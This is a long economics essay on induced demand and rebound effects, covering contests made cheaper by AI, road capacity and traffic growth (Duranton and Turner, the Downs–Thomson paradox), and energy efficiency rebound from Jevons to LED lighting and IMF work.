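The inference from choice to benefit fails in contests for a fixed prize, where one person can win only if another loses. Suppose ten equally qualified people apply for one job, which each of them values at $10,000. In a standard model that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, an applicant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. Someone who puts in effort x, out of a total X, at a cost of c per unit can expect to gain

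V × (x ÷ X) − c × x

where V is the value of the prize. Taking the others' effort as given, this is highest when V × (X − x) ÷ X² = c. If all n applicants reason the same way, X equals n × x, and each of them spends V × (n − 1) ÷ n². With ten applicants that is $900 each.

The result doesn't depend on the cost of effort. If an hour of work on an application costs $30, each applicant puts in 30 hours, spending $900 for a 10% chance of getting the job. If AI halves the cost of the same work, each buys the equivalent of 60 hours for the same $900 and has the same 10% chance. Demand for effort has an elasticity of exactly 1, so the rebound is 100%. The applicants gain nothing, and the employer may have twice as much to read. Each applicant still chose sensibly, because anyone who stayed at 30 hours while the others moved to 60 would have had only about a 5% chance.

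Economists can describe this as an externality, since each applicant's effort lowers everyone else's chances. But here the harm to others cancels the whole benefit, so the usual presumption in favour of extra use is a bad guide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this, writing that competition in legal services, scientific research and other fields is so strong that productivity gains from AI lead to arms races without producing much value for society.

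Few real contests are this pure. A better application can help an employer choose the right person, and a scientist who works harder on a grant proposal may end up with a better experiment. Plenty of AI use, such as translating a manual or repairing a program, involves no contest at all and takes nothing from anyone. It therefore matters how much of the growth in use goes into contests, and that share will differ between occupations.

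The welfare argument can include harm to people outside the transaction, but its simple version applies the same external cost to every use, whereas overload causes harm only once an office exceeds its capacity. Suppose the town's office can handle 60 letters a month with its existing staff, and each letter beyond that imposes $5 of delay on other people. Growth from 40 letters to 60 then produces a surplus of $60 and harms nobody. The next 20 letters add only $20 of surplus, because people send the most valuable letters first, and cause $100 of delay. Growth from 40 letters to 80 is therefore a net loss of $20. This total counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, so it would not change if the people delayed were the poorest in town.

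Delayed losses raise a different problem, because revealed preference assumes that people know what they are choosing. If each AI-written letter eventually costs its sender $3 in lost writing ability, residents who knew this would buy 50 letters at $2, not 80. Those who do not know buy the other 30 and are worse off for it. People can learn from a mistake whose effects appear within a week, but they have little chance to correct one whose effects take ten years to appear. Their preferences may also change in the meantime. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when AI changes the values by which people later judge it. Someone who no longer enjoys writing unaided may sincerely prefer the assistant, but that preference is weak evidence that they are better off.

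### What the two sides would need to find out

Much of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions:

1. How elastic is demand for AI? The answer largely determines whether efficiency gains lower or raise AI's total energy use. A high elasticity also means that people value the extra use, so it counts against AI only where the external costs are large.
2. Does volume itself do harm? The optimistic view needs offices, courts and volunteer projects to be able to expand or use AI to keep up. The pessimistic view needs them to stay close to their limits while submissions increase.
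3. Do displaced skills and institutions recover? If people can relearn a skill when they need it, losing it is a temporary cost. If the last people able to teach it have retired, or the institution that trained them has closed, the loss may be permanent.
4. Can people see the effects in time to respond? Resilience depends on somebody noticing a problem while it is still possible to fix. A backlog shows up in an office's records within weeks, but a gradual loss of skill or political leverage may go unmeasured for years.

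## Traffic growth after road building

Governments have counted vehicles and recorded the lanes they build for decades, so economists can measure induced demand better on roads than almost anywhere else. Drivers mainly spend time, rather than money, to use a congested road. Each driver also slows down the others, which is an externality, so roads show what happens when something becomes easier to use and overloaded at the same time.

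### Where the extra traffic comes from

Suppose a city widens a crowded motorway. On the first morning the same people make the same trips and arrive sooner. Others then respond, roughly in this order:

1. Within days, drivers on parallel roads switch to the motorway, and people who used to travel early or late to avoid the rush go back to travelling at the busiest time.
2. Over the following weeks and months, some bus and train passengers start to drive.
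3. People drive further than before, perhaps to a better supermarket two towns away.
4. They make trips that were not worth the delay before, and haulage firms send more lorries through the city.
5. Over several years, households move to cheaper homes further out, and firms build shops and warehouses near the junctions.

The Victoria Transport Policy Institute calls all the additional peak-period vehicles on a particular road "generated traffic". Only part of this traffic is induced demand, because drivers who change only their route or departure time add little or nothing to the total distance driven. People who switch from the train, drive further or make new trips do increase that total. Moves between cities are harder to classify, because a family that moves to a city with good roads adds to traffic there but reduces it in the place they left.

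Traffic stops growing when the road is again slow enough to deter more drivers. How much of the time saving remains depends on how many more people would drive if the trip were slightly faster. If a great many would, the road fills until it is nearly as slow as before.

### How much traffic roads cause

Cities with more lanes have more traffic, but this doesn't prove that the lanes caused it, because governments also build roads where they expect people to drive. Hansen and Huang (1997), in *Road supply and traffic in California urban areas*, partly addressed this problem by following the same Californian regions from 1973 to 1990, which let them control for permanent differences between regions and changes that affected the whole state. In metropolitan areas, a 10% increase in lane-miles was associated with an increase of about 9% in vehicle-miles four years later.

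That method can still mislead if officials add lanes where traffic is about to grow anyway. The planning scholar Robert Cervero objected in Access Magazine's *Induced travel studies inducing bad investments* that the link between roads and traffic might simply reflect good planning. He and Mark Hansen estimated both how much roads increase traffic and how much traffic leads to road building, using about twenty facts about politics and physical geography to separate the two effects. But Duranton and Turner (2011) point out in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* that some of these, such as climate, probably affect how much people drive as well as how many roads they have.

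Duranton and Turner used data on 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. To isolate cause they needed what economists call an instrument, something that helps to predict how many roads a city has but is otherwise unrelated to how much people drive there. They found three:

- the routes of major exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850
- the main railway lines of 1898
- a 1947 plan for the interstate highways.

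Modern highways often follow old exploration routes and railways, partly because explorers looked for easy ways across the country and builders later turned many abandoned railways into roads. Nineteenth-century railway builders were not planning for the car traffic of 1993. Duranton and Turner used these routes and a 1947 highway plan to predict each area's interstate lane-kilometres, then related traffic to the predicted lanes instead of the actual ones. This excluded lanes that a government had added because traffic was rising. They also controlled for population and geography, because the 1947 plan deliberately connected large cities, which have more traffic for other reasons.

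The preferred estimate of the elasticity is 1.03, so 10% more interstate lane-kilometres cause 10.3% more driving on interstates. This elasticity is with respect to road capacity, not price. At a value of 1, each lane eventually carries as many vehicles as it did before the expansion. With its margin of error, the estimate ranges from about 0.8 to 1.25. It is 0.75 using only the expeditions, 1.03 using only the railways and 1.10 using only the highway plan.

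Duranton and Turner's estimate was 0.86 in a simple comparison, and it rose when they removed the effect of traffic on road building. It should have fallen if Cervero's concern explained the correlation. They infer that, if anything, governments had built more roads where demand was weaker, perhaps to help cities that were losing jobs.

They also estimated where the additional traffic came from.

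| Source of the extra interstate traffic | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Lorries and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| Residents driving more | 9–39% |
| People moving to the area | 5–21% |
| Traffic moved from other roads | 0–10% |

The range for residents is wide because travel surveys don't record which roads people used. The low figure applies if residents spread their extra driving over all roads, and the high figure applies if they did all of it on interstates. The four sources account for nearly the whole increase only if each is at the top of its range. Still, little of the increase came from other roads, so most of the added driving was new to those cities.

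Road building can account for only a small share of traffic growth even when the elasticity is high. Between 1983 and 2003 the average area gained about 12% more interstate lanes, which by this estimate would produce about 13% more traffic. Traffic actually rose by 105%, so most of the growth had other causes. Attributing all of it to new roads would exaggerate their effect about eightfold.

### What the extra driving is worth

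New drivers benefit from their trips, so induced traffic does not by itself make a road a bad investment. In a 2009 working-paper version of their article, Duranton and Turner compared the value of faster travel with the cost of providing it. They estimated that 10% more interstate lanes would cut the time to drive a kilometre by only about 0.6%. An extra lane-kilometre was worth at most $227,000 a year to travellers on average, and cost about $519,000 a year to build and maintain. The benefit could exceed the cost in only five of the 228 areas.

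The calculation leaves out pollution, which would make new roads look worse, and any gains in productivity or access to land, which would make them look better. It also applies to a general expansion of the network, and Duranton and Turner accept that removing a particular bottleneck may be worth the money. Even so, it seriously weakens the argument that extra use must be a gain because people choose it. Each new trip is worthwhile for the person making it, but drivers slow each other down until little of the consumer surplus is left.

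### Europe and the effect of tolls

Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2021), in *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, studied 545 European cities between 1985 and 2005, using Roman roads as their main instrument. Their preferred elasticity is 1.2, close to an estimate of 1.24 that they cite for Japan. The margin of error is much wider than in the American study, and they concede the true figure could be as low as 0.7. Their estimate rises to 2.2 when they account for railways and falls to 1.4 when they add underground lines, so it depends heavily on the model.

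In cities without tolls, 1% more lane-kilometres led to 1.9% more traffic, compared with only 0.3% in cities where every motorway charged a toll. A likely reason is that widening a road removes the delay but not the toll, which still discourages some drivers. Most of these tolls existed to pay for construction, though economists also recommend charges designed to control traffic.

Garcia-López and colleagues warn that governments may have chosen where to put tolls partly based on traffic, which would distort the comparison. The estimate of 0.3 is also imprecise, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact figure. But the direction makes sense, and it suggests that a road's tendency to fill up depends partly on what drivers pay to use it.

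This study and the American one measured how far vehicles travelled. Neither measured speeds across all its cities over the whole period, and equal traffic per lane need not mean equal delay. Extra vehicles late in the evening, for example, delay few people. British data covering twenty years suggest that new capacity increases traffic, population and employment nearby without necessarily making roads more congested.

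### Recent disputes over the estimates

California law now requires the state's transport department, Caltrans, to assess how much extra driving a highway expansion would cause. Caltrans relies on an online calculator that uses an elasticity of 1.0 for interstates and 0.75 for other major highways.

Manville (2024), in *Induced Travel Estimation Revisited*, a report for UCLA's Institute of Transportation Studies, examines the controversy over this calculator. In one example, 20 new lane-miles in the Riverside and San Bernardino area produce 100.9 million extra vehicle-miles a year, or about 13,800 vehicles a day on each new lane. With an elasticity of 1, the traffic predicted for a new lane equals what the region's average lane already carries. This may be reasonable for an ordinary motorway in a large city, but it can be badly wrong for a particular bridge or tunnel. Caltrans is planning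 research on such bottlenecks and on estimates that leave out lorries.

People also disagree about rural roads, where there may be no congestion to remove. After a report recommended a different method for rural California, Volker and Handy (2025) replied in *Review of the Rural Induced Demand Study* that the report's case studies had not shown the effect to be substantially smaller there. Another analysis of the state's rural counties found no consistently strong effect, but had poor data on roads and traffic. Individual records from Israel point more clearly to a difference. Extra capacity had no effect on car use in rural areas, and the effect grew with population density. One would expect this if induced traffic comes mainly from people whom congestion had discouraged from driving.

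### The Downs–Thomson paradox

A wider road can even slow down every traveller, including those who never use it. Economists call this the Downs–Thomson paradox, after Anthony Downs and the British transport researcher J. M. Thomson. It can occur when people choose between driving and a railway that runs fewer trains when it has fewer passengers.

Imagine that 10,000 people travel from a suburb to the city centre during a two-hour rush. The numbers are invented, but each step follows from simple rules:

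- A train journey takes 35 minutes plus the wait. Each train carries 500 people, and the railway runs only as many trains as it can fill.
- A car journey takes 20 minutes plus 20 × (drivers ÷ road capacity) minutes.
- People choose whichever is faster, so they stop switching when the two journeys take the same time.

With a road capacity of 4,000, the system settles with 4,000 people driving and 6,000 taking the train. The city then widens the road, raising its capacity by a third to about 5,333.

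| Stage | Drivers | Train passengers | Minutes between trains | Journey by car | Journey by train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before widening | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10 | 40 min | 40 min |
| First morning after | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10 | 35 min | 40 min |
| After 1,000 people switch | 5,000 | 5,000 | 12 | 38.8 min | 41 min |
| When people stop switching | 6,000 | 4,000 | 15 | 42.5 min | 42.5 min |

At first, drivers save five minutes. Some train passengers then switch to driving, the railway cuts its service, and the longer wait leads more passengers to switch. Eventually, everyone's journey takes two and a half minutes longer than it did before the city spent any money. Nobody makes a foolish choice. A passenger who switches on the first morning gets to work sooner, but each one who switches makes the train slightly worse for those who stay.

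The cut in train service causes the longer journeys. If the city paid the railway to keep running a train every ten minutes, people would stop switching to driving once 5,333 were on the road, and the journey would take 40 minutes by car or train. The wider road would then leave journey times unchanged.

Widening the road a little more has a much worse result. Once its capacity exceeds about 5,600, no number of passengers can keep the trains frequent enough to compete, so all 10,000 people take the road and the journey takes almost 56 minutes. They would all be better off going back to the original arrangement, but no single passenger can bring back the train service. This is a simple form of displacement, in which individually sensible choices destroy an alternative that everyone would prefer to have kept.

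Real cities meet these conditions only in part. Many people have no railway nearby or need a car, and governments often subsidise trains when passenger numbers fall. New drivers may also come from places the railway never served. The evidence that people switch between road and rail is better than the evidence for the whole paradox. Garcia-López and colleagues found that 1% more railway reduced motorway traffic by about 0.5%, while Duranton and Turner found no such effect for buses, which get stuck in the same traffic as cars. Neither study tested whether railways cut their services after a road expansion, or whether everyone's journeys became slower.

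### Early warnings and missing traffic

Officials had noticed induced traffic by the 1930s. Sir Charles Bressey's survey of London's roads for the Ministry of Transport, completed in 1937, reported that the Great West Road, built alongside an older route through Brentford, soon carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route had. Traffic on the old route did not fall, and Bressey concluded that new roads create new traffic. By 1947 the American engineer Roy Jorgensen was trying to separate the traffic that new expressways generated from the traffic they diverted. In 1962 Downs argued that urban expressways fill up at peak hours however much capacity they have.

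British appraisals still mostly assumed that people would make the same trips whether or not the government built the road. In 1994 SACTRA, a government advisory committee, rejected this as a general rule. It concluded that induced traffic was real, and mattered most where roads were close to capacity or a scheme greatly reduced the cost of travel. Phil Goodwin, a member of the committee, summarised the evidence in a 1996 paper. On 151 improved roads, traffic was on average 10.4% higher than forecasts that left out induced traffic. On 85 older routes that the improvements were meant to relieve, it was 16.4% higher than forecast. He suggested that a typical improvement induces extra traffic equal to about 10% of the original flow in the short term and 20% in the long term.

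Even errors of 10 or 20% can remove most of the benefit on a congested road. Suppose a journey takes 15 × (1 + (v ÷ c)⁴) minutes, where v is the number of vehicles an hour and c is the road's capacity. Traffic engineers use formulas of this shape, though these numbers are again invented. With 4,000 vehicles an hour and a capacity of 4,000, the journey takes 30 minutes. The government then raises the capacity to 5,000.

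| Induced traffic | Vehicles an hour | Journey time | Benefit, in hours saved per hour of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 21.1 min | 590 |
| 10% | 4,400 | 24.0 min | 420 |
| 20% | 4,800 | 27.7 min | 166 |
| 25% | 5,000 | 30.0 min | 0 |

Each new driver counts for half the time saving, for the same reason that the extra letters in the earlier example brought half the surplus of the others. An appraisal that ignores induced traffic puts the road's benefit at 590 hours. The true benefit is 29% lower if traffic grows by 10%, and 72% lower if it grows by 20%.

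Models and environmental reviews still often fail to account fully for induced travel, according to *Updating the Induced Travel Calculator*, from the US National Center for Sustainable Transportation. In *Sensitivity Testing of Induced Highway Travel in the Sacramento Regional Travel Demand Model*, Rodier, Gibb and Zhang (2025) examined how one region's official model represents induced travel. They note that people have doubted such models since the 1970s, and warn that omitting induced travel understates both traffic and congestion when planners compare a region with and without a new road. Streetsblog USA, a news site that campaigns against car dependence, reported similar findings from Denmark, where leaving out induced travel made roads of doubtful value look worthwhile.

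### National forecasts that were too high

Planners underestimated traffic on individual roads, but British officials overestimated it for the country as a whole. In 1989 the government forecast that traffic would grow by between 83% and 142% from 1988 to 2025. By 2024 it had grown by less than 50%. The long rise in driving also stopped unexpectedly in the United States, where Americans drove about three trillion miles in both 2006 and 2014.

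Planners can overestimate national traffic and still leave out induced traffic, because a national forecast depends on population, incomes, fuel prices and how many people want a car, whereas induced traffic is the traffic that a particular road adds. Both errors make a road look like better value than it is. Planners exaggerate how bad congestion will be without the road if they expect too much traffic overall, and how much the road will help if they leave out induced traffic.

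### What planners could have foreseen

By the late 1930s, planners could have foreseen that new roads would attract extra traffic, at least in a busy city, and by the 1990s they could have estimated roughly how much. According to Duranton and Turner, most earlier studies that compared whole areas over time had found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates now look too low for large cities, but a planner who used 0.5 would still have been much closer than one who assumed no extra traffic.

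The timing of traffic growth was harder to predict. Hansen and Huang's estimate suggests that most of the new traffic arrives within about four years. Duranton and Turner's observations are ten years apart, so they cannot show how quickly a road fills. Population responds more slowly than traffic. In earlier work that Duranton and Turner cite, 10% more roads increased a metropolitan area's population by 1.3% after ten years and 2% after twenty, as people continued to move there.

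Where people and firms would settle was hardest to predict, because an elasticity for the average city cannot identify which suburb will grow. Yet where they settle can determine whether a road is worth building. Streetsblog USA describes a 2005 Californian study in which the net benefits of a suburban highway expansion fell by half if it led 60,000 people, only about 2% of the region's population, to move from urban to suburban areas.

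## Energy use after efficiency gains

Economists have argued about induced demand for energy since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain could rely on cheap coal.

### Jevons and British coal

In *The Coal Question*, Jevons observed that Britain's population had roughly doubled since 1800 while its coal consumption had grown at least eightfold. Many people hoped that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last longer, which he called "wholly a confusion of ideas". His main example was iron. When a blast furnace needs less coal, profits rise, new capital enters the trade, iron becomes cheaper and people buy more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. In Scotland, the coal needed for a ton of iron had fallen by more than two thirds, yet the ironworks burned ten times as much coal in 1863 as in 1830.

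Those figures imply that Scottish iron output grew at least thirtyfold, and better furnaces can't have been the only reason. Railways and shipyards needed iron, and some Scottish iron probably replaced iron from elsewhere in Britain, much as a new motorway takes cars from side streets. Jevons could not say how much coal the ironworks would have burned without the better furnaces.

British coal use was growing by about 3.5% a year when Jevons wrote, and at that rate the 86 million tons of the mid-1860s would have become nearly 2.7 billion a century later. Readers often mistake his totals of this kind for a forecast, and two Royal Commissions treated them as a failed prophecy. A. W. Flux, who edited the 1906 edition of The Coal Question, replied that Jevons had calculated them to show that such growth could not last. Growth slowed within twenty years, to an average of about 2%. Jevons expected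 Britain to lose its industrial lead because deeper pits would make coal more expensive, not because the mines would run empty.

Jevons's worst mistake was underestimating substitutes for coal. He thought that windmills and water wheels were near their limits, while the steam engine could become at least three times as efficient, so scientific progress would only make coal more dominant. He mentioned collecting sunbeams as a remote possibility. He concluded that a country whose wealth depended on coal would have to decline when coal became scarce.

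British coal output peaked in 1913 and is now lower than in 1700. *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (Fix, 2024) takes this as a sign that Jevons was right to worry about coal, but worried too early. That seems too generous to Jevons. Many British pits did become expensive to work, but oil, gas and imported coal replaced their output, and the country became far richer. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument "over-strained and exaggerated" (quoted in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question*, 2014). Jevons could still have been right that efficiency raises consumption, because that claim does not depend on coal having no substitutes.

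### The Khazzoom–Brookes postulate

Economists revived the claim after the oil crises of the 1970s. Daniel Khazzoom argued in 1980 that efficiency standards for appliances would save less energy than their supporters expected, and the British economist Leonard Brookes made a similar argument about whole economies. In 1992 Harry Saunders named the combined claim the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate, which holds that efficiency gains make a country use more energy than it would have without them.

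This is hard to test without a second economy that never had the gains, so economists rely on models. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms replace labour and machinery with energy when energy becomes relatively cheaper. In a standard model with a fixed fuel price, energy use is proportional to

Y × τ^(σ − 1)

where Y is the economy's output, τ is the efficiency with which firms use energy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that efficiency doubles:

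- If σ is 0, firms need energy and other inputs in fixed proportions. They use half as much energy, and the rebound is zero.
- If σ is 0.8, energy use falls by 13% before any growth in output, and the rebound is 74%.
- If σ is 1, energy use per unit of output does not fall at all. Output also grows a little because energy has become more productive. If energy makes up 5% of costs, total energy use rises by about 3.7% and the rebound is 107%.

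Saunders found backfire in a model of the last kind. Gillingham and colleagues object that his assumptions made backfire possible, just as assuming fixed proportions would have ruled out any rebound. They expect σ to be low, because energy is mostly useful together with other things, and cite a well-known model that uses 0.8. Even that value gives a large rebound in this simple calculation, though not backfire.

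The fuel price would also fall in practice, which would offset part of the saving. The share lost is d ÷ (d + s), where d and s are the price elasticities of demand and supply. It is 29% if d is 0.4 and s is 1, and 75% if d is 0.6 and s is 0.2. Gillingham and colleagues think 20 to 30% is most likely for oil, because producers can adjust their output considerably over the long run.

Economic growth could add to the rebound in several ways. Cheaper energy services could draw investment into energy-intensive industries, or an invention could spread, as when lighter materials for aircraft lead to lighter cars. Money saved on fuel could also put workers and factories to use, but only if some are idle. Gillingham and colleagues put the total rebound at roughly 60%, which they call a subjective assessment. Growth accounts for only 5 percentage points of that total, consumer responses for 30, and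 the fall in fuel prices for 25.

### Driving, electricity and heating

In the studies that Gillingham and colleagues trust most, the direct rebound for driving and household electricity is between 5 and 40%, and usually below 25%. The table lists some of the elasticities used to get that range.

| Place and period | Use measured | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1975–1980 | Petrol | 0.21–0.34 |
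| United States, 2001–2006 | Petrol | 0.03–0.08 |
| United States, 1997–2001 | Driving | 0.05 |
| California, 2001–2009 | Driving, new cars | 0.23 |
| Germany, 1997–2009 | Driving | 0.46 |
| Illinois, 2003–2004 | Household electricity | 0.10 |
| California, 1999–2007 | Household electricity | 0.09 |

Americans responded much less to petrol prices in the early 2000s than in the late 1970s, probably in part because they had become richer. Germans respond more than Americans do, perhaps because they have better public transport and more expensive petrol.

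Most of these studies measured the response to fuel prices rather than to efficiency. A driver sees the price of petrol at every fill-up but may hardly notice the saving from a more efficient engine. Findings differ on whether people respond to efficiency less than, as much as, or more than they respond to price. The estimates also cover fairly short periods, so they may miss slower changes, such as people moving further from work, which can happen over decades.

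Good evidence on heating is much scarcer. Gillingham and colleagues found only old studies with limited data for fuels such as gas and heating oil, and they warn against applying the electricity figures to those fuels. In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell reported rebound estimates for household heating from below 1% to 60%, and judged 10 to 30% most likely.

American regulators have to choose a single rebound figure for cars. When they set fuel-economy standards in 2012, they assumed 10%. In 2020 the Trump administration doubled the figure to 20% in a rule that weakened the standards, and the Biden administration later returned to 10%. Both figures lie within the range of the evidence, but they lead to different estimates of traffic deaths. If better engines cut the fuel cost of a mile by 20%, Americans would drive about 2% more under the lower assumption and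 4% more under the higher one. On three trillion miles a year, the difference is 60 billion miles. At roughly one death per 100 million miles, the higher assumption adds about 600 deaths a year to the estimated harm from stricter standards.

### Missing savings in Mexico and Michigan

Between 2009 and 2012, the Mexican government helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) compared participants' electricity bills with those of other households before and after the replacements. A new refrigerator cut a household's electricity use by about 8%, a quarter of what planners had predicted, and a new air conditioner increased it. The programme spent more than $500 for each ton of carbon dioxide it avoided.

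The rebound formula would give about 75% for the refrigerators and over 100% for the air conditioners. But Gillingham and colleagues point out that the new appliances may have differed in other ways. A larger refrigerator uses more electricity whatever its owner does, and people may run an air conditioner longer because it is quieter. The subsidy also left households with more money to spend. These changes matter when judging the programme, but they aren't responses to efficiency alone.

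In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) describe a home insulation experiment covering about 30,000 Michigan households that could apply for free improvements under a federal programme. The researchers encouraged a random group to apply and helped with the paperwork. About 6% of that group took part, compared with less than 1% of the others. Because the encouragement was assigned at random, the researchers could use the difference in energy use between the groups to estimate what the improvements saved.

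The improvements reduced energy use by 10 to 20%, but the engineering model had predicted more than three times the actual saving. If rebound explained the whole gap, it would have cancelled at least two thirds of the predicted saving. But turning up the heating should have made homes warmer, and Fowlie and colleagues found no significant increase in indoor temperatures. Most of the gap probably came from errors in the model, which may have overestimated how much heat the old houses lost. The improvements cost about twice as much as the energy they saved was worth.

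An error in the expected saving looks the same as rebound in the formula, but it needs a different remedy. A higher fuel price might discourage people from overheating their homes, but it would not correct a faulty prediction.

### Estimates for whole economies

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 estimates of economy-wide rebound and concluded that it may remove more than half of the expected energy savings.

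| Method | Estimates | Mean rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Computable general equilibrium models | 21 | 58% |
| Other macroeconomic models | 4 | 62% |
| Statistical analysis of historical data | 4 | 104% |
| Growth accounting | 4 | 46% |

A computable general equilibrium model is a set of equations for the producers, consumers and markets of an economy. Researchers run it with and without an efficiency gain to estimate the gain's effect, but the comparison holds only inside the model. In one British study, the rebound for electricity was 21% if the supply of labour was fixed and 47% if more people could take jobs as the economy grew. When researchers varied their assumptions, the estimates ranged from about 12% to over 200%. Nearly all the models assume that efficiency gains cost nothing. Real improvements cost money that people can't then spend on other things, which may reduce the rebound.

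Estimates based on historical data vary even more. In earlier work on 1980 to 2010, Brockway and colleagues applied two methods to the same countries. One gave a rebound of 13% for the United States, 13% for Britain and 208% for China, while the other gave 40%, 54% and 77%. Another study, of forty economies, found a mean of 150%, but its national estimates ranged from minus 2,716% for Brazil to 636% for Indonesia. Such results make the 104% in the table hard to trust. Brockway and colleagues give more weight to a study of American data by Bruns and colleagues, who tried to isolate efficiency changes unrelated to income or energy prices. They found that the rebound reached about 100% after four years.

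Gillingham and colleagues doubt that this literature establishes backfire, and are wary of models built on historical correlations. But their rough upper limit of 60% for the rebound is close to the models' averages. The two reviews differ more in emphasis than in their typical figures. If the rebound is that large, a government that counted on the full saving will miss its target.

Many climate scenarios may not fully account for rebound. World energy use per dollar of GDP fell by about 1.2% a year between 1971 and 2018, and many scenarios assume that it will fall more than twice as fast in the 2020s. Brockway and colleagues found that the models behind these scenarios leave out many of the causes of rebound. The documentation of four leading models contained almost nothing about rebound.

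### A forecast about LED lighting

Lighting is a good test of rebound forecasts because its price has fallen for so long. *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2006) estimates that lighting in Britain cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800, and that each person used about 6,500 times as much of it.

If the lower price caused all of that growth, the price elasticity was about 1.1, which is high enough for backfire. But average income also rose fifteenfold. If people's use of light grew in proportion to their income, the price elasticity was only about 0.76. Two centuries of data can therefore support either backfire or a substantial saving, depending on how much of the growth one attributes to income.

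Tsao, Saunders and colleagues (2010), in *Solid-state lighting: an energy-economics perspective*, used historical data to forecast the effect of LEDs. They found that societies had spent a fairly constant share of their income on light, about 0.72% of GDP:

amount of light = 0.0072 × GDP ÷ price of light

Halving the price then doubles the amount of light people use, so the elasticity is 1. If LEDs followed this pattern, people's use of light would rise in proportion to its efficiency, and the electricity used for lighting would keep growing with the economy. Tsao and colleagues presented this as an extrapolation and noted that regulation or changes in demand for light could make it wrong.

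The prediction that electricity use for lighting would grow in step with GDP was wrong for the United States. According to the Department of Energy, lighting used about 700 terawatt-hours in 2010 and 641 in 2015. Had it grown with GDP, it would have reached about 780. Many of those early savings came from efficient lamps other than LEDs, which were still uncommon. The Energy Information Administration's estimates of lighting use in homes and commercial buildings then fell from 412 terawatt-hours in 2014 to 219 in 2020. The pandemic had emptied many offices by 2020, and changes in method may explain part of the drop, but a fall of nearly half is still far from growth in step with GDP.

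Most Americans already had enough light indoors. Someone who replaces a 60-watt bulb with a 9-watt LED would need six or seven LEDs to use as much electricity as before, and few people want a living room that bright. *The Generalized Jevons Paradox and the Future of Energy* (Oman, Espagne and Fressoz, 2026) cites later work by Fouquet, which found that British demand for energy services first became more sensitive to price as the country developed, and then less so. An elasticity from the age of candles and gaslight was therefore a poor guide to demand in a rich country in 2010.

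The forecast was more accurate for outdoor lighting. Satellite measurements by Kyba and colleagues showed that the artificially lit area of the Earth grew by about 2.2% a year from 2012 to 2016. Tsao and colleagues' forecast also covered the whole world, including places where people still had little electric light, so the American figures refute it for only one rich country. In 2010 it was reasonable to expect people to use more light, but the historical data could not show whether they would use twice as much or ten times as much.

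### The "Generalized Jevons Paradox"

In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Oman and colleagues propose that Jevons's paradox applies to energy and materials throughout the world economy. They measure efficiency as world GDP divided by the amount of a resource used or pollution emitted, and compare it with total use or emissions. For greenhouse gases, efficiency and total emissions rose together between 1900 and 2023, and a straight line accounts for 88% of the variation (R² = 0.88). Each extra dollar of GDP per kilogram of emissions was associated with about 17 billion tonnes more emissions a year. They found similar patterns for water and, since 1985, for nitrogen fertiliser.

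The correlation is real, but it is weak evidence that efficiency raised emissions. Emissions equal GDP divided by this measure of efficiency, so when efficiency improves, emissions will still rise if GDP grows faster, whatever the reason for the growth.

Efficiency and energy use can be strongly correlated even without any rebound. Suppose GDP grows by 3% a year for reasons unrelated to energy, while efficiency improves by 1.2% a year and saves exactly what engineers expect. After fifty years, efficiency is 82% higher and energy use is 2.4 times its original level. The R² between them is above 0.99, higher than the one Oman and colleagues report, but energy use would have been 4.4 times its original level without the efficiency gains.

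Any two quantities that grow for decades will be correlated, and Oman and colleagues calculated one of their variables from GDP. They write in a footnote that "spurious correlation is not a concern" because their variables mainly describe energy and the environment, but that does not answer the objection. The regression also leaves out a long exception in the nitrogen data, from the early 1960s to 1984, when farmers used far more nitrogen each year while its efficiency fell.

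In *Understanding the Jevons Paradox*, York and McGee (2012) distinguish the claim that efficiency and consumption often rise together from the claim that one causes the other. Oman and colleagues do not keep to this distinction, because they call their paradox an empirical observation and not an economic law but conclude that higher efficiency "leads to" higher energy use. To show causation, they would need efficiency gains caused by something unrelated to growth, much as Duranton and Turner used old railway routes to isolate the effect of roads. Bruns and colleagues attempt something similar, and their study is better evidence for a large rebound.

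The paper's historical material is more convincing. New sources of energy have often increased demand for old ones. Making a car in the 1930s took about seven tonnes of coal, roughly the weight of the oil the car would burn in its lifetime. British coal mines in the early twentieth century used at least 3 million cubic metres of timber a year to hold up their tunnels, about as much wood as Britain had burned for fuel in the 1750s. These examples show that coal's share of energy can fall while its total use rises. But they are about the materials that technologies need, and would hold even if nobody responded to efficiency gains.

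### When rebound is small, large or above 100%

Rebound tends to be small when something other than energy limits use. In an American trial that Gillingham and colleagues describe, households received efficient washing machines, and the price elasticity of clothes washing was only 0.06. People own a limited number of clothes, and each extra load also has to be dried and folded.

The rebound tends to be larger for producers that use a lot of energy and can sell much more when their prices fall. One model in Brockway and colleagues' review gives a rebound of 28% for efficiency gains in ordinary industries and 80% for gains in the energy industry itself. In a Norwegian model, the rebound was modest in fishing and road transport but above 100% in metals. Jevons's ironworks fit this pattern because fuel was a large part of their costs and the market for iron was growing fast.

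The estimated rebound can also depend on the area studied. A model of Scotland produced a rebound of over 130% because cheaper Scottish electricity won customers in England, while a similar model of the whole United Kingdom gave about 30%. Some of Scotland's additional energy use replaced energy use in England, so adding up regional rebounds would overstate the total.

The studies that Gillingham and colleagues collected don't clearly show a larger rebound in poor countries, though one might expect it there, as in poor households. Most elasticities in those countries were between 0.1 and 0.4, much as in rich countries. But the data were weak, and short-run estimates would miss families who buy their first refrigerator or car years later.

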